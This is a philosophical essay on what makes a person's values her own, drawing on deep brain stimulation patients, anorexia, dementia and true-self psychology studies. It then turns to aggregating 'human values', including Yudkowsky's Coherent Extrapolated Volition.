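People can also work to lose a value. Callard mentions a bitter wife who hates her husband and may feel that she can respect herself only by withholding affection from him. Marta's wish to see her former partner ruined could be like this. Suppose that, unlike before, she comes to want to lose it.

The Stoic philosopher Epictetus advised people prone to anger to count the days they went without it. At first they would get angry every other day instead of every day, then every third day, and after thirty days without anger they should offer a sacrifice to God. The fifth-century Buddhist scholar Buddhaghosa described a meditation that extends goodwill from oneself to a dear friend, then to someone neutral and finally to an enemy. After a year of either practice, Marta might no longer want her former partner ruined. Alternatively, her sister, tired of hearing about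 him, might slip a drug into Marta's coffee that removes the wish in a week.

If Marta is equally content afterwards, an endorsement account gives the same verdict on both results. Elster would classify the training as character planning. Mele wrote his rule for attitudes a person has, but we can extend it to ones she has lost.

| How the wish disappears | Does it bypass her capacities? | Who arranged it? | Is the change her own doing? |
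|---|---|---|---|
| She trains for a year | No | Marta | Yes |
| She takes a drug to end it | Yes | Marta | Yes, because she chose the bypassing |
| A friend argues with her until she sees no point in it | No | The friend, with her participation | Largely |
| Her sister drugs her coffee | Yes | The sister | No |

Taking the drug herself is still not quite the same as the training. During her year of practice, Marta gradually learns what it is like to want his ruin less. She might discover that the anger was keeping up her courage to testify against him, and decide to keep some of it until the trial. With the drug, she must decide once, in advance, and she may regret the result as Alice regretted her addiction.

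Training can also serve other people's interests. Isaiah Berlin objected to the idea that people become free by giving up desires they can't satisfy, since a tyrant could then free his subjects by conditioning them to want only what he allows. Epictetus was born into slavery, and a slave who has trained himself not to mind being enslaved is convenient for his master. If Marta began meditating because her former partner's lawyer told her that decent women don't hold grudges, the year of effort would still be hers, but her calm wouldn't mean that her former partner had done nothing wrong.

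Marta's sister may have meant well, and Marta may be better off without the wish, but her sister took it from her.

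## Patients whose values changed, and how observers judge them

Mele imagined brainwashers who changed Beth's values overnight. In real life, surgeons can now change some patients' moods and tastes by adjusting an electric current, and illnesses such as anorexia and dementia can change what people care about without anyone manipulating them.

Deep brain stimulation sends a current through electrodes implanted in the brain. Doctors use it mostly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. The main effects of stimulation usually wear off within hours once the current stops, so a patient, unlike Beth, can sometimes look back on one state of mind from the other.

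### Bedridden or manic

The Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described the best-known case in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). Three years after an operation for deep brain stimulation, a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease became manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabilizer did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgment returned, but he could no longer leave his bed. No setting relieved both problems, so he could either live in a nursing home, lucid but bedridden, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. The doctors considered him competent to decide only without stimulation, so they followed the choice he made in that state. He chose the ward, and they had him legally committed there.

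The choice is plausibly his own, since he made it while competent and after living in both conditions. It is less clear whether the wishes he has while the device is on are his own. Suppose he wants to buy a yacht he can't afford. He probably endorses the wish while manic, so Frankfurt's account would count it as his. Mele's rule would normally exclude the wish, because the current bypasses his capacities for controlling his mental life, but Mele makes an exception for bypassing that a person arranges himself, as this man did.

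That exception should not cover every desire that results from a person's choice. Someone who chooses to get drunk at a wedding has not adopted every wish he will have by midnight. Marta takes a drug to end her craving, so she chose that change. The Dutch patient may have chosen treatment only to be able to walk, and accepted the mania as a side effect. His doctors could therefore honor his choice of treatment and still stop him from buying the yacht.

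Another possibility, raised by the philosopher Felicitas Kraemer in *Authenticity or autonomy?* (2013), is that the patient felt authentic under stimulation and saw his life without it as alienating. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative because it rests on Kraemer's interpretation, not on anything the patient said. The criticism is fair, but the more obvious explanation, that he wanted to walk, is also a guess.

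Leentjens returned to the case years later, with Horstkötter and de Wert, in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* ("Ethical considerations in the treatment of psychiatric disorders with deep brain stimulation", 2017). They point out that divorce and widowhood also change people's values, roles and understanding of themselves. They think the ethical question is whether patients find such a change disruptive or liberating. That is close to an endorsement account, but the 2004 patient shows that we also need to know which of a patient's judgments counts. A man may well feel liberated while manic, yet he may be appalled at his debts when he is lying in bed with a clear head.

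Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, imagine Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. Her stimulator improves her movement but lowers her mood. With it on, she turns down a difficult operation that might remove the cancer, and with it off she feels able to face the surgery. She understands her options and passes the legal test of competence in both states. Meier and D'Sa propose that doctors ask patients to make such decisions twice, once with the stimulator on and once with it off. If the answers match, the stimulation has not influenced them, and if they differ, doctors should investigate further.

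If a patient gives the same answer with the device on and off, that is good evidence that the preference is the patient's own. If the answers differ, the one given with the device off isn't necessarily more authentic. Ruth has Parkinson's disease in both states, and the disease can affect mood too. Her cheerfulness with the device off might also lead her to underestimate the recovery. If her answers differed, her doctors would be in much the same position as Marta's surgeon would be if Marta accepted the operation after hearing a number and refused it after watching a film.

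### Mr. B. and Johnny Cash

Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014), in *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation*, describe a Dutch patient they call Mr. B. He had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years when surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward. Within six months, his score on a standard severity scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and confident, and began to call himself "Mr. B. II".

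Music had never mattered much to the patient, though for decades he had liked Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and especially the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. From then on he listened almost exclusively to Cash, bought all his CDs and DVDs, and paced the room feeling like the hero of a film. Years later he still wasn't tired of the songs. But whenever the stimulator's batteries ran down, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favorites.

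Mantione and colleagues considered whether the patient had acquired a new compulsion. They decided he had not, because he enjoyed the music, felt no anxiety beforehand and was not upset if someone stopped him from listening.

On an endorsement account, Mr. B.'s taste for Johnny Cash is his own while the device is on, because he is delighted with his new taste. Historical accounts disagree about him. He passes Christman's later test, since he remarked that the taste seemed to go together with the stimulation and showed no sign of feeling alienated from it. Mele's rule is less favorable. If the current produced the taste directly, it bypassed his capacities, and he had agreed only to treatment for his disorder. But Mele's rule disqualifies an attitude only if the person also cannot shed it. Mr. B. could presumably shed this one by switching off the device, though his disorder might then return.

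The return of Mr. B.'s old favorites when the batteries run out doesn't show that he really preferred the Rolling Stones all along. By the same reasoning, the real Mr. B. would have severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, since that presumably returns too, and he had had it for longer than he had liked the Stones. Few people would say that his compulsions were more truly his than his calm. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, quote a similar point from Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill. Continued obsessions might fit the life story of someone with a long history of the disorder, but we might still think that her real self would be better off without them.

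### How common such changes are

Philosophers have written a great deal about a few striking patients. In 2018, Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found very few first-hand studies supporting the widespread claim that deep brain stimulation changes people's personality, identity or authenticity. They suggested that the debate had become a speculative bubble.

Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agreed that claims about personality change after stimulation had been exaggerated, but not that they had been refuted. They also warned that the trials Gilbert's group wanted might not be able to show whether stimulation directly causes such changes. One difficulty is that relief from an illness changes people too. A man may become more assertive because he can walk again. Wilt, Merner and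 colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, found that the research still lacked randomized trials.

The evidence since then is mixed. A systematic review, *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, lists mania among the more common psychiatric disorders after the kind of operation the Dutch patient had. However, Scherrer, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease*, report that most before-and-after studies found fewer patients with diagnosed impulse-control disorders after surgery. Patients often take less dopamine medication once they have a stimulator, which could explain the improvement. Comparisons of the same patients with the device on and off give less consistent results.

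Interviews suggest that some patients undergo lasting changes. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and relatives said the patient had become more impulsive, irritable, selfish or emotional. One caregiver said that a man now cried at films, though "he was never like that". Some of these changes disappeared after a few months, but others remained. Psychiatric patients may see change differently. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that such change may be part of recovery, because people with fewer intrusive thoughts can act more in line with their own desires.

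So a surgeon would be wrong to warn every patient that they may wake up with someone else's values. But an account of what makes values a person's own still has to be right about Mr. B., even if no other patient is like him.

### When an illness feels like part of oneself

In a study published in 2003, Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart interviewed ten girls and young women with anorexia nervosa, aged 13 to 21. Most understood their illness and could reason about treatment, and did well on a standard test of competence. Yet some said being thin mattered more to them than anything else, including staying alive. Some described the anorexia as a separate thing that had taken them over, while others called it part of who they were, and one thought her whole personality would be different if it magically disappeared.

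A patient who wants to be rid of her anorexia resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and on his account her wish to be thin is not truly hers. Patients who call anorexia part of themselves don't necessarily endorse it, just as a woman can say that her temper is part of who she is and still wish it gone. Someone who says this may mean only that the trait has a large role in her life, which is roughly what Scanlon thought could make a desire someone's own. An interviewer would need to ask each patient both whether the wish to be thin is part of her and whether she wants to be moved by it.

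Even if she says yes to both, a historical account could object that she formed her opinion while ill, and that starvation affects how people think and feel. But the illness often begins in the early teens. Beth had settled values that the dean erased, whereas a girl who fell ill at 13 may have had no adult values to lose. By 21 she has grown up with anorexia, and there may be no definite answer to what she would have valued without it, just as there may be none to what Marta would have valued if nobody had barred her from music.

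Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu try to combine the two kinds of account. On their view, a person's true self consists of the values and rational beliefs that fit together and that she continues to hold over time. They would encourage patients to reflect on changes in themselves both with and without deep brain stimulation. Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope object that if a patient is struggling to find out which of her desires are authentic, it doesn't help to tell her that any she commits herself to will be. The combined view answers this objection because it lets her check a desire against the rest of what she cares about.

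However, over a long illness, the rest of a patient's life can come to fit the illness. After ten years, her routines, friendships and sense of achievement may all depend on her weight, and her occasional wish to eat may be what conflicts with everything else. Pugh and colleagues could reply that some of the beliefs supporting her values are irrational, such as the belief that she is fat. That reply works for some patients, but not for one who knows she is dangerously thin and values being thin anyway.

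Pugh and colleagues also warn that talk of authenticity can disguise paternalism. If a patient is about to die, her doctor may have excellent reasons to feed her against her will, and can give those reasons without claiming that her true self wants to eat. If she is grateful afterwards, that would be some evidence in favor of the treatment, but she would also be grateful if the treatment had simply replaced her values.

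### Margo

Andrew Firlik, a medical student, wrote about a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She told him she was reading mysteries, but her place in the book jumped from day to day. She painted the same simple picture repeatedly. He thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, who has Alzheimer's. He supposes that before she fell ill she signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed the disease, and that she now has another illness, which doctors could easily cure. He distinguishes experiential interests, in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, in having a life that is good as a whole. Margo still enjoys her sandwiches and her painting, but Dworkin thinks she can no longer form opinions about her life as a whole. He concludes that her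 earlier opinion should prevail and that we should let her die.

Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that many people take life as it comes and don't care much about its overall shape. Someone who signs such a document also knows little about what dementia will be like for her, and may expect to be miserable when she will in fact be content. Dresser thinks we owe more to the woman as she is now, who is enjoying herself.

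Margo has forgotten the document, so she does not endorse it now, and on an endorsement account the conviction behind it is no longer hers. But if she can no longer take sides among her desires, she doesn't endorse her wish for another sandwich in Frankfurt's sense either, so on this account she has wishes but no values. Dworkin in effect treats her last endorsement as valid until she can make another. On a historical account, her old conviction can still count as one she formed in a good way. But historical accounts are meant to identify which of the values a person has now are her own, and Margo may no longer have this one.

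The executor who buried Marta beside her husband also relied on an old request that nobody had withdrawn. His decision was easier, though, because carrying out the request did not deprive Marta of anything she could still enjoy.

Agnieszka Jaworska argued against Dworkin in 1999 that people can lose their grasp of their lives as a whole and still value things. In her view, a person values something, rather than merely desiring it, if she thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it or if her self-respect depends on it. One of her examples is Dr. B., an Alzheimer's patient who took part in a psychologist's research. He was proud of contributing to science and dismissed the day center's games as filler. He could not have told the story of his life, but he clearly held a value, and Jaworska thinks caregivers should help him live by it. Her argument is convincing for Dr. B., but it is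 hard to tell whether it applies to Margo, because nothing Firlik reported shows whether she would have thought it a mistake to give up painting.

These questions affect what some patients do while they are still competent. Belgian law requires a person to be competent both when she requests euthanasia and when a doctor carries it out. This protects someone like Margo from euthanasia based on a document she has forgotten. But Demuynck (2026), in *Hoe bepaal je of iemand wilsbekwaam is* ("How do you determine whether someone is competent?"), reports that Lode Deconinck, who had early-onset dementia, had to choose euthanasia sooner than he wanted because he might otherwise have lost the right to decide.

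### Finding the good in people

When doctors, relatives or philosophers discuss patients whose values have changed, they often appeal to what the person is really like "deep down". Psychologists have found that this judgment depends a lot on what the observer morally approves of.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) described people who had changed for the better, for the worse or in morally neutral ways, such as a deadbeat father who became a good one or someone who switched from preferring cats to preferring dogs. Their 130 participants decided whether each change came from the person's true self, surface self or neither. The true self meant "the deepest, most essential aspect of his being", and the surface self meant things learned from society or others. Participants chose the true self more often for improvements.

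Lee and Feldman repeated the experiment with 803 Americans in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025). Each participant read about four improvements, four changes for the worse and four neutral changes. On average, they attributed 68% of the improvements, 54% of the changes for the worse and 36% of the neutral changes to the true self. The table gives the percentage who chose the true self for each moral change.

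| What changed | Change for the better | Change for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior as a police officer | 79% | 50% |
| Business practices | 78% | 51% |
| Attitude to terrorism | 77% | 46% |
| Behavior as a parent | 72% | 63% |
| Attitude to ethnic minorities | 66% | 56% |
| Drinking | 65% | 35% |
| Behavior as a romantic partner | 63% | 68% |
| Behavior as a boss | 44% | 59% |

The overall effect was about half as large in the replication as in the original. Partial eta squared, the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor accounts for once other factors are set aside, was 0.39 in the original and 0.20 in the replication. The pattern was reversed for bosses, and there was no clear difference for romantic partners.

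The second study in the original paper is more informative because liberals and conservatives judged the same changes. Conservatives would tend to approve of some, such as from unpatriotic to patriotic or from gay to straight relationships. Others would appeal more to liberals, such as from sexist to egalitarian. The 201 participants rated how far each person's true self had emerged. Each side saw more of the true self in the changes it favored, but the effect was small, at 0.04. In Lee and Feldman's replication it was 0.35. Their 414 liberals gave the liberal changes an average of 6.1 on a nine-point scale and the conservative changes 4.9. Their 218 conservatives gave them 5.6 and 6.6, respectively.

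Lee and Feldman also asked participants how well each change fitted social norms. The answers were only weakly related to judgments about the true self, so participants were not just repeating what they thought society expected.

In a third study, Newman, Bloom and Knobe described a man whose beliefs about homosexuality conflicted with his feelings. Observers tended to identify his true self with whichever side they morally approved of, the belief or the feeling. This pattern doesn't fit any of the philosophers' accounts. Watson would look to the man's considered judgment, and Arpaly and Schroeder might well look to the feeling, but on neither account does the answer depend on the observer's politics.

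The tendency to see the true self as good seems to be widespread. In 2018, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found it among people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and among Americans with a low opinion of human nature. In 2014, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked which changes would make someone a different person, for example if a pill altered one part of their mind. Participants thought changes to moral traits mattered more than changes to memories, perception or tastes. Wong and Feldman have since replicated that work.

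In 2015, Strohminger and Nichols also surveyed 248 relatives of people with neurodegenerative diseases. Relatives were most likely to feel that a patient had become someone else if the patient's moral character had changed, while memory loss made little difference. If this holds generally, Margo's sweetness would help her visitors see her as the same woman, even though she had forgotten most of what she once cared about.

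*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reports five experiments in which the belief that people are good deep down influenced judgments about what someone values, whether he is happy and whether he is weak-willed. This belief therefore bears directly on claims about a patient's real values, even if people use the phrase "true self" only when psychologists ask them about it.

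### Approval and evidence

When a father says that his daughter doesn't really value thinness, he may partly be expressing a wish that she didn't. The experiments give reason to suspect this even if he is sincere, because the participants presumably didn't think they were reporting their politics. The experiments also lend some support to Isaiah Berlin's distrust of rulers who claim to know what their subjects' real selves want.

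But the influence of approval has limits. Participants still attributed more than half of the changes for the worse to the true self, so they were willing to believe that someone was bad deep down. Some of the disagreement between liberals and conservatives may also come from different beliefs about the facts. A liberal who reads about someone moving from gay to straight relationships may suspect that his family pressured him, which would matter on a historical account. Disagreement about patriotism is harder to explain this way.

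The "surface self" option has a similar problem, because it combined being superficial with coming from other people. A participant might think that a drinker who gave up alcohol at his wife's urging cared deeply about staying sober, and no option would fit that view well.

The experiments also leave open whether there is a fact about what a person values. Parents overrate their children's singing, but the children still sing well or badly, and we can find out by playing a stranger a recording. Pugh and colleagues make a related point about authenticity. People may tend to see the true self as good, but it could be bad, and their usual way of judging it may be wrong.

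The findings do weaken arguments that depend mainly on how readers feel about a story. In Mele's example, psychologists turn Sally from kind to murderous overnight, and it seems obvious that the new values aren't hers. To find out how much this reaction depends on which values readers approve of, we could reverse the story, so that a woman who has carefully made herself cruel wakes up kind. Readers who then call the kindness her true self are not applying Mele's rule, because the psychologists bypassed her capacities just as completely. We could test the Huckleberry Finn example in the same way, since most readers are glad that he helps Jim and may too easily agree that his sympathy reveals more of him than his conscience does. Arpaly and Schroeder can answer that their criterion is how well a motive fits with the rest of his personality, and that someone who disapproved of helping Jim could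 apply it too.

The same check would help Marta's friends. They thought the phone call to her cousin was more like her than her hatred was, because she had always helped people in trouble. Suppose instead that she had been spiteful all her life and had made one kind phone call. If they would then say that the call showed her better nature, they weren't basing their judgment on her history.

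## From one person's values to humanity's

Marta's friends can argue about what she values because they have known her for years. Nobody knows humanity that way, yet people speak of "human values" as if billions of people shared one character. Anyone who wants to act on these values has to decide whose they are and what to do when people disagree.

### Five meanings of "human"

"Human values" can mean anything that any living person values, or only what most people value. It can also mean what is typical of the species, in the way that having two legs is typical even though some people don't. Some writers use it for what people would agree on if they knew more and thought longer. In its widest sense, it covers anything a human mind could come to value.

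We can compare these meanings by applying them to revenge, a life of silent prayer and large stacks of paperclips. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a law-abiding human sect whose members fill their garages and backyards with boxes of paperclips.

| "Human values" are | Revenge | Silent prayer | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| what any living person values | Yes | Yes | Only if such a sect exists |
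| what most people value | Perhaps | No | No |
| what is typical of the species | Probably | Probably not | No |
| what people would converge on | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not |
| anything a human mind could value | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If human values include every living person's values, then they include both Marta's wish to see her former partner ruined and his wish to be left in peace. A city council can't act on both. Counting only the values held by a majority would give the council an answer, but it would exclude a monk's lifelong devotion to silence, which is odd, since he is human and the value is his. It would also make human values change with every shift in public opinion. If human values are the ones people would converge on, they might include some that nobody alive has thought of yet.

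### What evolution gave people

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay on how AI systems could learn what people value, argues for the species-typical meaning of human values, which it defines as the evolved adaptations that lead people to prefer some outcomes to others. Examples include liking flowers, seashores, temperatures around 75°F, honesty, and freedom within limits. Some of these adaptations serve a person and her relatives, such as wanting all the money in the town's bank vaults, while others help people live in groups, such as being willing not to take that money.

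Evolved tendencies give only a partial ordering of outcomes, in which some pairs have no ranking. For example, nearly everyone ranks human extinction below both a free but quarrelsome society and a close-knit but strict one, but human nature may provide no ranking between the two societies. In that case, someone who puts freedom first and someone who puts cohesion first both have human values, and we would need some other way to choose between them.

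This approach lets scientists study what people typically want without first settling what is good. The essay concedes that evolutionary psychologists find it much easier to propose such explanations than to test them. One commenter objected, more fundamentally, that evolved values conflict, include a drive for power, and favor a person's own tribe. The essay answers that the definition covers only what people broadly share, and that the human sense of fairness extends to every member of one's society, which now spans the globe.

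I don't think this answers the point about tribes, because people broadly share a tendency to favor their own group. A sense of fairness that evolved among people who hunted together does not automatically cover strangers on other continents. Someone has to decide to extend it to them, and that decision, though good, is a moral judgment that biology doesn't supply.

The definition also needs adjusting for tendencies that no longer serve people well, such as a love of sugar that gives them diabetes. An AI could respect that love of sugar or the tastes people would have if they had evolved among supermarkets. The essay settles on asking what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "also were more evolved", though perhaps only somewhat more evolved. But people who had evolved in a world with contraception would presumably have a stronger desire for children. A couple who want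 sex but not children could reasonably object to an AI that counted this stronger desire as theirs.

### Leaving spite out of the count

Other theorists start from the preferences people actually have and filter out the objectionable ones. The economist John Harsanyi took this approach in "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977). As a utilitarian, he thought society should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, but he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that we care about other people's preferences out of goodwill, and goodwill toward a sadist does not require us to help him hurt anyone. In his view, a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but his malicious preferences should not count when we decide what is good for society.

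This is a candid way to treat Marta, because Harsanyi can grant that her spite is her own and still refuse to count it.

Ronald Dworkin excluded much more. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished personal preferences, about what a person herself will have or do, from external preferences, about what others should have or do. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theater, and some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their wish, each swimmer benefits from both his own preference and theirs. Dworkin called this double counting and thought it violated the utilitarian promise to treat everyone as an equal, whether the external preference was kind or cruel.

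Carlsmith describes a similar category, "meddling preferences", which concern what other people do in matters that are properly their own, such as the neighbor's objection to the paperclips next door. But many moral convictions are also about other people's lives. A free man who opposed slavery in 1800 had an external preference, and so does anyone who wants a stranger's children to be safe at home. Dworkin could answer that slaves and children have rights, which should protect them regardless of how many people wish them well. That is a good answer, but it means that counting personal preferences isn't enough.

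The laundering Goodin defends filters people's wishes before a government adds them up, whereas rights limit what the government may do afterward. He also points out that people launder their own preferences when they have to argue in public. Marta, for example, is unlikely to tell a town meeting that she supports a plan because it would ruin someone.

### A vote on the market

Suppose a town of 100 people has to decide whether to close its street market. Fifty-five people prefer to close it and 45 prefer to keep it. Forty of the 55 want a park there instead. The other 15 want to ruin stallholders they hate. One of them, Marta, hates her former partner, who has a stall there. If a planner removes the 15 spiteful preferences, keeping the market wins by 45 to 40.

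Suppose ten supporters of the market never shop there and only wish the stallholders well. Dworkin's distinction would exclude them too, and A would win by 40 to 35. The planner could also ask what the 15 would prefer if they felt no spite, instead of counting them as having no preference. If 11 would like a park and four would like to buy cheese, A wins again.

| What the planner counts | A: close the market | B: keep the market |
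|---|---|---|
| Every preference | 55 | 45 |
| Every preference except the spiteful ones | 40 | 45 |
| Only personal preferences | 40 | 35 |
| What each person would prefer without spite | 51 | 49 |

The planner finds each of these totals by counting or asking, but he cannot tell from the townspeople's preferences about the market which total expresses the town's will. If he announces that the town values its market, he has partly made that value by choosing a rule. The rule may still be an excellent one, for example if it keeps the council from closing a market to please people who hate the cheese seller, which I would not want.

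The result would more plausibly be the town's own if the townspeople had chosen the rule themselves. If all 100 had agreed years ago to ignore malice in public decisions, Marta would have helped to exclude her own wish, much as she might take a drug to end her craving. But if they disagree about the rule, they need another rule to settle the disagreement.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, tried to leave as many of these decisions as possible to the people concerned. He asked what an AI powerful enough to reshape the world should do, and wanted its programmers to have no more say than anyone else. He proposed that the AI begin by working out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

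Yudkowsky introduces volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take A, but Yudkowsky says there is a sense in which he wants B. A helper could tell Fred about the mistake, hand him B, quietly move the diamond into A, burn A, or let Fred learn to choose more carefully.

So far, Fred is in the same position as Marta with her herbs. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and we ask him what the code of a powerful AI should look like. He would need years of education to answer, and different possible Freds would write different code. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of them.

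Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can go wrong as the extrapolation goes further:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. There might be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can work out in advance.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. If you got the banana you would not want it, and if you didn't get it you would complain.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. You would readily agree with a short-distance volition, but would need long education and argument to accept a medium-distance one. A long-distance volition would be incomprehensible to you.

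Marta might have felt any of a wide range of things about music without the adults' ban, and her attitude to cigarettes is muddled. Galaxy Joe's taste for patterns of light is far from anything Carlsmith now wants.

Yudkowsky thinks that one person should not extrapolate another's wishes beyond short distances. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky exempts a powerful AI from this rule, partly because people predict each other badly and like to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". He thinks an AI that carried out a disastrous wish after Fred had ignored its warnings would be little better than a murder weapon.

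### The definition, clause by clause

Yudkowsky calls his definition poetic, but each clause has a job.

| Clause | What it requires | Example or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | True beliefs | Fred asks for box B |
| "thought faster" | More time and ability to think | Someone finds a simpler way to reach a banana, with three ropes and a teddy bear |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | The character people aspire to | Fred gives up his plan to kill Steve |
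| "had grown up farther together" | People who influence one another | Nobody makes up her mind alone in a padded cell |
| "converges rather than diverges" | Predictable results | The AI leaves options open where people have yet to decide |
| "cohere rather than interfere" | Agreement, weighted by strength | A strong, clear wish of 10% may counter a weak, muddled wish of 60% |
| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | People's own choice of which desires to include | Fred can have a desire left out of his volition |
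| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | A procedure that can rewrite itself | People may replace it with something else entirely |

The rule about strength is hard to apply. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but suppose each of the 60 gets a strength of 1, halved for muddle. The 10 win by 40 to 30 if each of them gets a strength of 4, but lose by 30 to 20 if each gets 2. Choosing between these figures requires a common scale for different people's wishes, and there is no agreed way to construct one.

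In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred plans to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

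He generalizes this by distinguishing "human", meaning what we are, from "humane", meaning what we wish we were, and says the AI should follow both. "Humane" ordinarily means kind, but his definition guarantees only that people get closer to whatever they wish to be. Fred wishes he hated less, but if Marta wanted to stay angry, becoming more the person she wished she were would make her angrier. The other clauses might still remove her spite.

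Yudkowsky thinks most people would like to be better, but calls his grounds for thinking so "worthless reasoning". He worries that perhaps only 20% of people are nice, or would become nice. The other 80% might then vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them, or vote to exclude the 20%.

He still refuses to filter the results in advance. When someone proposes extrapolating compassion but not hatred, he replies that the preference for compassion is itself a human judgment, which the AI should find by extrapolating people's wish to be better. He also declines to write in a bill of rights, because he thinks he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. At most, he allows a "Last Judge" who could look at the outcome and switch the AI off but not change anything. This approach respects Marta more than Harsanyi's rule does, but it puts her former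 partner in much more danger.

### More weight to "no"

Objections would count for more than positive wishes. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something specific than to bring it about, and it would discount predictions about people's distant future selves less steeply when those predictions were warnings. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80% chance that our distant selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecakes.

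The asymmetry is sensible, since people can usually correct an omission later. It also protects ownership to some extent, because a veto from an incomprehensible future self interferes less with a person's life than an order would. But later in the same text, Yudkowsky had come to think that these rules might suit a finished society but could make a bad starting procedure too hard to replace, so it might not include them at all.

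Yudkowsky's opinion of the text changed as he wrote it. He predicted that it would be out of date within weeks, then added that this had taken two days, though what he had written "isn't too far from the mark". He had been confusing a procedure for asking what people want with a description of a nice place to live. He also said that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. The essay on evolutionary psychology repeats the claim that he considered the text obsolete almost at once. That claim is true of some details but misleading about the central proposal. Carlsmith quotes a later description in which Yudkowsky still recommends the proposal for a very advanced AI, provided that the builders are extremely confident they can give the AI complicated goals.

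### Who gets extrapolated

Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating the values of everyone alive. He asks what advice an atheist programmer would give to terrorists who were building an AI and honestly feared making a mistake. Neither side would want the other to write its present convictions into the AI. Both could accept extrapolating the values of all humanity, even if each privately expected the rest of the world to end up agreeing with it.

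He considers giving each person an AI that follows her own volition, but rejects this as a starting point because it could never lead back to a shared decision. It could also have strange results for infants, because a six-month-old does not want to become an adult human. An AI that extrapolated only what was in the infant's mind might turn the infant into something else. The wish that babies should grow up into people is mostly their parents' wish, which makes it an external preference by Dworkin's distinction.

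Carlsmith asks why the extrapolation should stop at humans. He thinks that if AI systems whose interests mattered morally already lived among us, they should plausibly have a say too, because Yudkowsky's reasons for including all of humanity, such as fairness and not being a jerk, would also apply to them. The essay on evolutionary psychology calls it a category error to give moral weight to any intelligence that was built rather than evolved. Neither position follows from humanity's extrapolated wishes, because someone must first decide whose wishes to extrapolate.

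### From Marta's selves to everyone's

Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that the AI may have to extrapolate each person's values before it can extrapolate humanity's. If so, Sobel's objections to fully informed advisers also apply to extrapolating humanity's values. Their parliament of possible Martas avoids only some of these objections.

But an AI that used such parliaments for everyone would also have to combine them. Suppose Marta, her sister and her former partner each have five possible selves who vote between A and B. Three of Marta's selves prefer A, as do three of her sister's, but all five of her former partner's prefer B. If each parliament decides first and the three people then vote, A wins by two to one. If all 15 selves vote together, with the same preferences as before, B wins by nine to six.

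Yudkowsky could reply that he wants to predict a population rather than any one person. He imagines an AI that is 99% sure that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated humanity would agree on something, even if it can't predict what Marta would think. Pollsters make this kind of prediction, and a majority that large might hold under any reasonable way of counting. But polling depends on there being a fact about how each person will vote. If there is no definite fact about what most people would want after extrapolation, the AI's estimate has no clear meaning.

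### Would people agree?

The proposal works only if extrapolated people agree on a lot, and Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect this. He argues that many disputes rest on factual mistakes that knowledge would correct, others on poor solutions that people would abandon if they thought better, and some on impulses that people would rather not have. He also argues that hatreds cancel out while love adds up. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other.

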